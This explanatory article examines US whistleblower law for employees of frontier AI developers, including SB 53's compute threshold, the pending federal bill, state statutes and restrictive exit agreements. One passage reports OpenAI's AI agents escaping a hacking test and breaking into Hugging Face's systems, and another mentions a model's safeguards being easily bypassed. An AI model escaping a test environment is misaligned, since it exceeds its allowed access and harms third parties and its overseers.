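# Whistleblower protections for employees of frontier AI developers, and the compute threshold that decides who is covered

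## What does a whistleblower law do, and what is a frontier AI developer?

A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing or danger through their work and reports it to someone who can act on it. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for such reports. In the United States, lawmakers passed most of these laws industry by industry, to protect workers such as railroad crews, food packers and the staff of publicly traded companies. In September 2025 California enacted one for the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a similar bill is before the US Congress.

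Suppose a safety tester at an AI company finds that a model due for release gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, once its safeguards are bypassed with a little work. She tells her managers, but they release the model anyway, which no law forbids. She wants to warn the government. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal think tank, uses a case like this to show a gap in California's general whistleblower statute. The statute is strong, but it protects reports that someone has broken a law or regulation, so it would not cover her warning.

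If no other rule protects the tester, the company may dismiss her for speaking up. Employment in the United States is "at will" by default, which means either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law forbids the reason. Whistleblower statutes are exceptions to that default. Courts in many states have also barred employers from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy, and a report that helps public safety often qualifies for this protection. But as LawAI explains, even a lawyer often cannot predict how a particular court will rule on particular facts. The best argument for writing the protection into a statute is that the tester must otherwise decide whether to speak without knowing whether the law protects her.

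### The five parts

A whistleblower law must specify whom it protects, what they may report, who may receive the report, what retaliation is forbidden, and what a worker can win if the employer retaliates anyway. A gap in any one of these five can leave a worker with nothing, even if the other four are generous.

Lawyers call the range of people a law protects its personal scope. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than fifty federal statutes with whistleblower provisions, but each covers only a particular area. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* warns that the statutes differ significantly from sector to sector, with the clearest disparities between older and newer laws. Coverage also depends on how a law defines a worker.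 Developers often let outside organizations test a model before release, and a tester who works for one of these organizations has no employment relationship with the developer. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the pending federal bill, conclude that the bill would probably not protect her, even though it covers independent contractors as well as employees.

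A whistleblower law's material scope is what an employee may report under it. California's general statute is too narrow to protect a tester at an AI company who reports a danger that breaks no law. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most of the federal civil service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). It protects reports of illegality, waste, and a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," even if no one has broken a law. A tester employed by a government laboratory could rely on that protection, but one at a private AI company could not, because the act does not cover private employers.

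The third part is the list of people who may receive the report. OSHA, the Labor Department agency that investigates complaints under 25 of the federal statutes, lists the usual channels in its manual for investigators: a manager with authority to correct the problem, a government agency, and Congress. Disclosures to the press are less clearly protected. OSHA's manual counts talking to the media about an unsafe workplace as protected activity and cites a 1982 court decision for it, so Gitau and colleagues go a little too far when they call it unprecedented in the United States to let employees take a disclosure directly to the public. But that protection concerns hazards at work, and a tester who took her findings about a biological weapon to a newspaper would be unwise to count on it. Legislators also have a reason to be cautious about protecting such disclosures, because publishing the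 details of a dangerous capability can help other people reproduce it.

The law forbids retaliation, which includes more than firing. OSHA's test is whether an action could dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting. Its examples include demotion, threats, blacklisting with other employers, and reporting a worker to the immigration authorities. OSHA also tells its investigators to look into transfers to duller work with poorer prospects, such as moving the tester off model testing, even if her salary stays the same. A resignation counts as a dismissal if the employer deliberately made conditions so bad that a reasonable person would have felt compelled to leave.

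To seek a remedy, the worker typically sues or files a complaint with an agency. A successful claim brings money, the old job back, or both. A few laws also provide rewards for valuable information, such as those the Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of securities fraud. Deadlines can matter as much as the size of the award. A worker has 30 days to file a complaint under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, 90 under the main aviation law and 180 under the trucking law. The federal AI bill would generally allow six years.

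### Honest mistakes and disputed motives

Safety testing produces uncertain results. If biologists later established that the model's instructions would have failed in any real laboratory, the tester would have reported a danger that did not exist. Most whistleblower laws would still protect her if she had a reasonable belief, meaning good grounds for the report when she made it. For federal employees, the *Whistleblower Protection Act Fact Sheet* (2024) defines the test as whether peers with equivalent knowledge could agree with the whistleblower's concerns. For our tester, those peers would be other testers who had seen the same outputs. She would not need proof, but sincere alarm alone would not be enough. She would keep the protection even if she had a grudge against her boss, though the grudge might affect how far a judge believed her. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53*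 (2025), the new AI law usually known as SB 53, uses the phrase "reasonable cause to believe" for the same idea.

Stricter rules exist but are rare. Under one described in OSHA's manual, a truck driver who refuses a trip on the ground that it would violate a safety regulation is protected only if the trip would actually have violated one.

It is usually harder to establish why the employer acted. Few managers write in a termination letter that they are firing someone for making a report. They cite poor performance or a reorganization, and the worker has to show otherwise. OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements common to all 25 statutes the agency handles: the worker did something the law protects, the employer knew or suspected it, the employer took action against the worker, and the two events were connected. An employer can infer who made a report. OSHA's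 manual gives the example of a complaint to the authorities about the only lathe in a plant, which the employer can trace to the only lathe operator. An employer could identify the likely source about as easily if a report concerned a biological-weapons test that three people ran.

Many modern federal laws split the burden of proving whether a worker was punished for a report. The worker must first show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. At trial, she must show this by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely than not. A contributing factor is anything that, alone or with other factors, tends to affect the decision in any way, so the report need not have been the main reason. If the worker succeeds, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. OSHA explains this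 higher standard as highly probable or reasonably certain.

The company might dismiss the tester three weeks after her report, citing missed deadlines. She could point to the timing, to a manager who turned hostile once he learned of the report, and to colleagues who missed deadlines and kept their jobs. That could well be enough for the first step. The company would then need convincing evidence that it would have fired her for the deadlines alone, such as a record of dismissing others for the same lapses.

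The leading recent case is *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, where securities rules required him to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew his reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him, and UBS fired him. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent," something close to hostility. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer that treats a worker worse because of a protected report breaks the law whether or not it bears him ill will. UBS had argued that without an intent requirement, innocent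 employers would be liable for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court answered that the second step already protects them, since an employer escapes liability by showing that it would have treated an otherwise identical employee who had made no report the same way.

Not every worker gets these terms. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the worker must show that the punishment would not have happened without the report. Six environmental laws take a middle position, in which the report must have been a substantial factor and the employer can respond by showing that it would more likely than not have done the same anyway. SB 53 and the pending federal bill both use the contributing-factor model. California goes further in its wider employment law. Under SB 497, a punishment within 90 days of a protected report counts as retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.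 Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt the same rule.

### Which employers count as frontier developers

SB 53 applies only to a "frontier developer," a term whose definition depends on two others. One is "foundation model," which means a general-purpose AI model. Under the statute, it must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general rather than specialized output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind today's chatbots qualify because the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A spam filter doesn't qualify because it does only one job.

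Developers train such a model by having a computer process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that turn inputs into outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, often given in FLOP (floating-point operations), and is a rough measure of how large a project the model was. A "frontier" model ordinarily means one of the most capable of its day, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the word that way. California's legislators needed something they could count, so SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It defines a frontier developer as a person, which legally includes a company, who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one.

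10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second, roughly the pace of the world's fastest supercomputers, would take a little over three years to perform that many. AI developers do it in months by running tens of thousands of specialized chips at once. Only an organization with a lot of money can attempt this. A hospital that pays to use somebody else's model is not a frontier developer, because it hasn't trained a model itself.

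Whether SB 53 protects the tester can depend on how much computing power her employer uses. If two people made the same discovery about two equally dangerous models, only the one whose employer had crossed the compute threshold could use the new law. Bommasani and colleagues describe such thresholds as often imperfect but necessary.

### From the open letter to the pending bill

AI whistleblowing became a political subject in 2024, when current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the technology. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a contentious bill on the safety of large AI models, and asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. Their working group's final report, dated June 17, 2025, named whistleblower protections among the main ways to make the industry more transparent.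 SB 53, which followed, won over some prominent opponents of the vetoed bill, and LawAI judged that it was plainly written to minimize controversy. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

Congress has moved more slowly. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025 with cosponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. The Office of Senator Chris Coons said in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging staff from going to the government. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's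 *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

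## Why treat employees of AI developers as a separate group?

The tester in the bioweapons example has seen what the model wrote once its safeguards failed. Regulators, journalists and customers see only the finished product and whatever the developer chooses to publish, which is often little. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. They averaged 31 percent for disclosing the steps they take to reduce risks and 15 percent for disclosing what happens to their models after release. Bommasani and colleagues, who cite these scores, note that most of what outsiders know about a developer's practices comes from the developer itself.

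Supporters of special protection start from this gap. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to recognize its dangers. Governments could also learn about dangers from mandatory safety tests, outside audits and incident reports, but US law required almost none of these when Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025. They also do not expect such tools to make insiders unnecessary. Securities trading is among the most thoroughly regulated activities in the country, yet the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 440 whistleblowers since 2012.

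Information can also fail to reach people inside the company. Many large developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules for testing models and responding if one proves dangerous. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, observe that the people who carry out such a framework know whether the company is following it, while senior managers, directors and staff on other teams may not. If managers withhold a tester's results, the board may never learn of them.

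Most known whistleblowers in other industries were also insiders. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined cases from 1978 to 2020 and found that at least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported. The clear exceptions were Erin Brockovich and Harry Markopolos, the analyst who warned about Bernard Madoff's fraud. The cases came from lists of notable whistleblowers, so the proportion may differ among those who never made the news.

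### Dangers that break no law

A company can do something dangerous with a new technology long before lawmakers decide whether to forbid it. Bullock and Arnold illustrate this with the file-sharing service Napster. When it started in 1999, nobody was sure whether it was legal. By the time courts had settled this, new services were using slightly different technology. Lower courts found those services lawful, but the Supreme Court reversed them in 2005. The music industry could survive six years of uncertainty, but people could die during a similar delay over a model that helps people build weapons.

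Bullock and Arnold also imagine a company under heavy pressure to match its rivals. A routine evaluation shows that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. After a disaster, an inventive prosecutor might find a charge that fits, because some American criminal laws are very broad. But an employee deciding beforehand whether to report the problem can't count on that. Bommasani and colleagues give the simpler example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which might not have broken any law when they wrote in 2025.

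A real incident raised the same problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test of their hacking skills and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk and warned the government beforehand. Before the break-in, she could have reported only a weakness in a test setup, which is not generally a crime.

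In principle, this reason for treating these employees separately is temporary, because once a legislature forbids a dangerous practice, ordinary whistleblower law covers employees who report it. But legislators are unlikely to forbid a practice if nobody has told them about the danger.

### What speaking up can cost

An AI researcher who loses her job can lose much more than her salary, because leading developers pay a large part of their staff's compensation in equity (shares or rights to shares). Employees of a private company can't sell these on an exchange. Sayidali and colleagues explain that staff often depend on tender offers, in which the company arranges for them to sell, so the company has a great deal of control over when they get the money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned when he refused to sign a lifelong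 promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Even without such a threat, a researcher with most of her savings in her employer's shares has a reason not to publicize its failings.

Dismissal can also force foreign staff to leave the country, even if the employer never threatens them with deportation. Workers on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsoring employer, change their immigration status or go home. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States reserves for people who help law enforcement.

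The job market is a less convincing reason to treat these employees separately. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their researchers tend to know one another, so a reputation for disloyalty could spread quickly. In *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast episode about the federal bill, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein joked that about a thousand key engineers all go to the same parties. But researchers' skills are in demand, and California restricts noncompete agreements, so they move easily between developers. Charlie Bullock, the guest, suggested that a machine learning engineer who lost a very comfortable job might have to settle for a slightly worse one. He said this shouldn't in theory deter somebody who expects a catastrophe, but immediate comforts can influence people's decisions more than one would expect.

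These pressures also exist outside AI. Biotechnology start-ups pay people in shares that are hard to sell, and software companies of every kind employ people on visas. By themselves, the pressures are a reason for better protection across the technology industry. Employees of AI developers differ because they face these pressures while working on something that could do enormous harm without anyone breaking a law.

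### The Right to Warn letter and California's study

Kokotajlo was one of 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter of June 4, 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. The former OpenAI employees who signed by name were Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had worked at Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still did. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

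The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only weak obligations to tell governments what they know. Current and former employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies accountable. Yet broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves, and ordinary whistleblower law focused on illegal activity. They asked developers to commit to four principles:

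1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with pay that a person has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
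4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The promise about confidential information is the most demanding for companies. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily. But they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public until their company had such a process. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate, and a company and its critics would probably disagree.

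Some developers have since promised part of what the letter requested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's assurance that employees can report concerns about its framework, anonymously if they wish, with protection from retaliation. But the assurance concerns Microsoft's own reporting channels, and the signatories also wanted a way to report to regulators and an outside organization. Such a promise also depends on the company continuing to honor it.

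A year later, Bommasani and colleagues discussed the letter in their study of AI policy for Governor Newsom. They see whistleblowers as a way to check what developers report about themselves, part of an approach they call "trust but verify." They set out the choices that legislators would face, using the federal Whistleblower Protection Act as a guide, but did not endorse a particular bill.

Bommasani and colleagues thought that protecting contractors and other third parties as well as employees could make developers more accountable, but would also cost more because companies might need additional reporting channels. They found that many existing laws focus on violations, and suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports about a broader range of risks, as people already do in cybersecurity. They also wanted clear reporting procedures, partly to protect trade secrets and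 keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it. They noted that existing protection is generally stronger for public employees, although private companies build most foundation models. They deliberately did not address how the state would enforce such a law or how it would interact with nondisclosure agreements, both of which matter a great deal to an employee deciding whether to rely on the law.

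### The tester under the older laws

Before any legislature passed a whistleblower law for AI, the tester's protection depended mostly on where she worked. Suppose she is an employee and now wants to go to a government agency.

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the most important statute is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. Its protections are broad in many respects. The text on FindLaw forbids retaliation against an employee who reports to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She is protected even if reporting is part of her job, which is useful for employees hired to find dangers, and even if the employer only suspects that she may report something. An employer that retaliates may owe her a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and a court can award her attorney's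 fees.

But section 1102.5 covers only violations of a law or regulation, so the tester's warning falls outside it. She might have a claim if the company had also lied about the test results, because she could then reasonably suspect fraud or deceptive advertising. An independent contractor who ran the same tests would have a weaker claim, because the section protects employees. It also lets employers act against staff who breach trade secret confidentiality.

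She would be much better protected at a New York office. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) protects a worker who reasonably believes that an employer's practice "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety," even if the practice is legal. It also protects former employees and independent contractors. Before going to a public body, a worker must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. The tester has already told her managers, and they went ahead with the release. She could have skipped this step if the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that her supervisor already knew and wouldn't act.

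If the company retaliated, she would have two years to sue and could have a jury decide the case. She could ask for her job back, lost pay and, if the retaliation was willful, punitive damages. If her case had no basis in law or fact, the court could make her pay the company's legal fees.

New York's law used to be much weaker. In an older version on Justia, a danger counted only if a violation of law had created it, so the tester would have had the same problem as in California. Justia's *2022 New York Laws* (2022) contains the broader wording. On the Lawfare podcast, Bullock called New York's protections "pretty light," which fits the older version better than the present one.

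Illinois has had a similar rule since January 1, 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited* protects an employee who reports to a government agency, a supervisor, a company officer or a board member. She needs a "good faith belief" that the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, and she doesn't have to notify the company before going to the government. The National Law Review explains that Illinois previously required "reasonable cause" and that the new standard may be easier to meet, although the state's courts had not yet defined it. A tester who was sincere but careless might have a better chance in Illinois than in New York. Illinois is also an exception to the usual state rule that a report must concern a violation, though Sayidali and colleagues mention only New York.

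Both states also treat threats over a worker's immigration status as retaliation. But neither law would normally help a tester who works in San Francisco. Bullock noted that the Illinois act defines an employer as anyone who employs a person in the state, which probably includes most large developers. That helps their staff in Chicago, but it doesn't necessarily let someone working in California bring a claim.

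### How specific the danger must be

New York and Illinois share the phrase "substantial and specific danger" with the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which judges have been interpreting for decades. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after she spoke to a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staff member about her force's budget and its consequences. The board that hears federal employees' appeals treated her remarks as a disagreement over policy and found them unprotected. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the board had used the wrong test. Her remarks could both criticize policy and reveal a danger to the public, so the court sent that part of the case back. Similarly, under the current statute, as published by govinfo, a complaint about a lawful policy decision counts as a disclosure only if the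 employee reasonably believes that it is evidence of a substantial and specific danger or another listed wrong.

According to the judges in *Chambers*, whether a danger qualifies depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. A harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify. The judges quoted two examples from a 1978 Senate report. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains in general terms that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment is not.

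The tester's case is much closer to the nuclear engineer's. She can identify the model, the test and the kind of weapon. The model is already on the market, its safeguards are easy to bypass, and the harm could be enormous. The company would reply that nobody will be hurt unless a stranger decides to commit mass murder and has the skill to follow the instructions. That argument is serious, and a judge may have little experience with this kind of danger. But a reactor's cooling system also has to fail before anyone is hurt, and the tester has better evidence than most people who warn about a future accident.

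A colleague who fears that the company's next model will escape human control may find it harder to show that the danger is "substantial and specific". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that the nature and timing of AI risks may be extremely difficult to determine in advance, and that experts disagree about them. One proposal would instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. This would help the colleague, but it could also protect many disclosures based on vague worries. Bullock told Lawfare that the phrase "substantial and specific" is useful for filtering those out, and gave the example of a Google employee who believed that an early chatbot was sentient.

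### Federal law and the courts' own rule

The Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't cover private companies like the tester's employer, but Congress has given similar protection to employees of federal contractors, first through a pilot program in a 2013 defense law and permanently since 2016. This protection also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger. If the tester's employer sells AI to the government, she may be able to argue that she is protected, though her argument would be less certain if the dangerous model had nothing to do with the government contract.

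Industry-specific whistleblower statutes don't protect a tester at an AI developer who warns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects railroad workers who report hazardous safety or security conditions, and the Food Safety Modernization Act protects whistleblowers who manufacture, pack or transport food. A railroad worker who reports a dangerous stretch of track therefore has a federal protection that the tester lacks, although the tester's warning may concern many more lives. The Occupational Safety and Health Act covers private employers generally, but it concerns hazards at work, and a biological weapon mostly threatens people outside the company.

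Two financial laws come closer to protecting the tester. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud, and the Dodd-Frank Act protects and rewards people who report securities violations to the SEC. Releasing a dangerous model isn't in itself fraud or a securities violation. But if the company had told investors that the model passed safety tests it had failed, the tester could report the false statement and might receive 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. If the company had told investors nothing false, neither law would protect her for warning about the weapon.

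She could still turn to the judge-made rule against firing people for reasons that offend public policy. *Illinois Whistleblower Law*, a guide by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, lists decisions in that state going back to 1978. The tester could plausibly argue that dismissing someone for a warning about biological weapons offends public policy, and she might win. California's courts, however, look for a policy based on a constitution, statute or regulation, so she would again have to find a suitable law. The rule also mainly covers firing, so it might not help if the company moved her to duller work instead.

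### Whether a general law would be better

New York and Illinois protected people like the tester without writing a law about AI. California could do much the same by extending section 1102.5 to cover reports of dangers to public health and safety. A general law would be simpler, because a worker wouldn't need to know whether her employer had trained a particular kind of model. It would also be fairer, because an engineer who discovers a lawful but deadly practice at a chemical plant has as good a claim to protection as someone who tests AI. Bullock told Lawfare that he had seen proposals for a general federal law and had always assumed that Congress could pass one. Rozenshtein wondered whether the Constitution would allow it.

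Supporters of an AI law reply that the United States has mostly protected private-sector whistleblowers industry by industry. Sayidali and colleagues see advantages in this approach because legislators can respond to the ways a particular industry keeps its insiders quiet. In finance, legislators acted only after the damage was done, and regulators later added rules against the tactics companies had used to buy silence. Sayidali and colleagues argue that lawmakers already know how AI developers can discourage reports, for example by threatening employees' equity, and so have no reason to wait for a disaster. LawAI adds that a new law would attract attention, and that an employee who already had some protection might be more willing to come forward after seeing a news story about a statute that clearly applied to her.

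The history shows that a separate law for AI would be normal, but not that it would be better. Congress passed much of the existing patchwork in reaction to one scandal after another. A general statute can protect people who report dangers that break no law at least as well as a specialized one, and it covers many more people. A specialized statute is more useful for problems such as illiquid equity and sensitive technical information. It may also be easier to pass, since Bullock and Arnold found support for AI whistleblower bills even among libertarian-minded commentators, who might not welcome a broad expansion of workers' rights.

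Another objection is the need for secrecy, which deserves more weight in AI than in most industries. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's technical secrets by hiring one of its employees. Hostile governments could also learn from public disclosures. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Those incidents involved outside businesses rather than whistleblowers, but they show that sharing sensitive information has risks even when the purpose is legitimate.

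Legislators can reduce this risk by protecting reports to officials who can keep secrets. A general law may do this less well. New York's section 740 defines "public body" to include any member or employee of an elected local government, so as far as that law is concerned, the tester could send her findings about the weapon to a town council clerk. A law written for AI could direct her to an office experienced in handling such material.

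If the law protects only reports to the government, however, its value depends largely on whether the government acts on them. Rozenshtein worried that officials with little power over AI might do nothing, and thought the federal bill would have more effect if it also protected disclosures to the *New York Times*. Bullock replied that governments have to learn about a technology before they can regulate it well, and that employees can still talk to newspapers anonymously. They can, but the law may not protect them if the company identifies them.

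Rozenshtein also suggested that strong protection could backfire. Companies might screen applicants for loyalty or share test results with fewer employees, so fewer people would have anything to report. Bullock accepted the possibility but saw no sign that AI companies were worried enough to do this, since they had hardly opposed the federal bill. This is weak evidence, because a company that sees no point in publicly fighting a popular bill may still restrict access to its test results once the bill becomes law.

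Other critics would object that a law about catastrophes neglects harms that AI already causes. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* discusses whistleblowers mainly as a way to expose discrimination and bias. Rozenshtein asked about children addicted to chatbots, and compared this with Frances Haugen's disclosures about children and Meta's social media. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she raised concerns about child safety, though the company denies any connection.

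Older whistleblower laws handle some of these harms better than the tester's case. Much discrimination is already illegal, so a California employee who reports that a hiring model unlawfully rejects women can use section 1102.5. Addictive design is harder because a lot of it is legal. An employee with good evidence that a chatbot was injuring children's health could argue that it posed a substantial and specific danger, a standard that doesn't require a minimum number of victims. She would have a much harder time under a law that protected only warnings about mass casualties. The objection is therefore a good reason to protect reports of smaller dangers as well, whether in an AI law or a general one.

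## Can a contract stop an employee from speaking?

The tester may worry more about a contract she signed on her first day than about the statutes. Technology companies often require employees to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to share confidential information. The results of an internal weapons test are plainly confidential, so before she writes to a government agency, she needs to know whether the company could sue her for disclosing them.

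Some companies also use a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism even when it rests on public facts. Suppose a former employee reads her old company's published safety report and tells a journalist that the tests were careless. An NDA wouldn't forbid this, because she has revealed nothing secret, but a non-disparagement clause would. New staff usually sign an NDA when they are hired. Companies often ask for a non-disparagement clause when somebody leaves, in return for severance pay. If an employee breaks either agreement, the company can sue for its losses or ask a judge to order her to stop.

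### Why an unenforceable promise still deters

LawAI explains that American courts usually let competent adults sign away their rights unless the contract would violate an important public policy. Judges sometimes use that exception to excuse whistleblowers who broke an NDA. An employee can bargain away her own interests, but a promise to hide a crime also harms people who never agreed to it. The tester's case is harder because the company broke no law by releasing the model and would argue that no established policy favored her warning. A judge might also excuse a confidential letter to an agency but still hold her liable for a newspaper interview.

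This uncertainty helps the company. Suppose the tester's lawyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a court would refuse to enforce the NDA, and that she would lose $1 million if the court did enforce it. Her expected loss is $200,000 before legal fees, and she gains nothing personally by speaking. The company loses little if a judge rejects the clause. Many people would stay silent at those odds, even though a court would probably rule for them.

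A company can discourage its staff from speaking without meaning to. LawAI points out that cautious companies may adopt very broad NDAs simply because broad wording seems safer, and that very few people seriously consider turning down a job over the hiring paperwork.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that OpenAI had been giving departing staff a nondisclosure agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the part they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely worth millions of dollars.

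Two of these terms made the agreement unusually effective. The secrecy term kept people who had signed from warning colleagues who were about to leave, or from explaining to a reporter why they wouldn't comment. The threat to equity let OpenAI enforce the agreement without going to court. A company that sues over criticism normally has to prove what the criticism cost it. If OpenAI canceled a former employee's equity instead, that person would have to sue to get it back and bear the cost and uncertainty of the lawsuit.

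Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement, putting at risk nearly $2 million, which he said was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't signed it, he could talk about it.

OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. OpenAI apologized, promised to remove the provisions from future contracts, and told former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. If Altman was right, the episode is good evidence that a clause can keep people quiet without being enforced. But OpenAI changed its contracts because of bad publicity, and as LawAI notes, the law that had allowed this pressure stayed the same.

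Lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the SEC. They relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The lawyers argued that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC and required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

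The rule applied to OpenAI even though its shares did not trade on a stock exchange. In 2023 the SEC fined another private company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive their whistleblower rewards. But the rule is seriously limited because it protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. A company could comply by adding an exception for the SEC to its agreements, and the tester would still have no right to tell biosecurity officials about the weapon.

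### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

Some British employment contracts at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, contain a similar promise. The public learned of it through two resignations in October 2026. Biddle interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently. She became uneasy when she learned about Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to Israel. In April, the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday, and she quit in October.

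On October 21 Liguori told the BBC that in principle she could never criticize Google. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month over Google's military work, posted the clause online. He had signed it in 2024 as part of a confidentiality agreement. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch objected that the clause made no exception for protected disclosures. He said he had made a formal protected disclosure about this in September and nothing had changed. In another post, quoted in Paul's *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (2026), he wrote that the contracts made staff afraid to speak about AI safety and the use of AI in war.

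Liguori's interview prompted other British employees to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984." A few may have forgotten what they had signed, in which case the publicity may have made them more nervous at first. The publicity also put pressure on Google.

In response, a Google executive told staff on October 30 that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. On November 3 a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires and removed the part of the clause that applies after employment ends. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns and its policies against retaliation.

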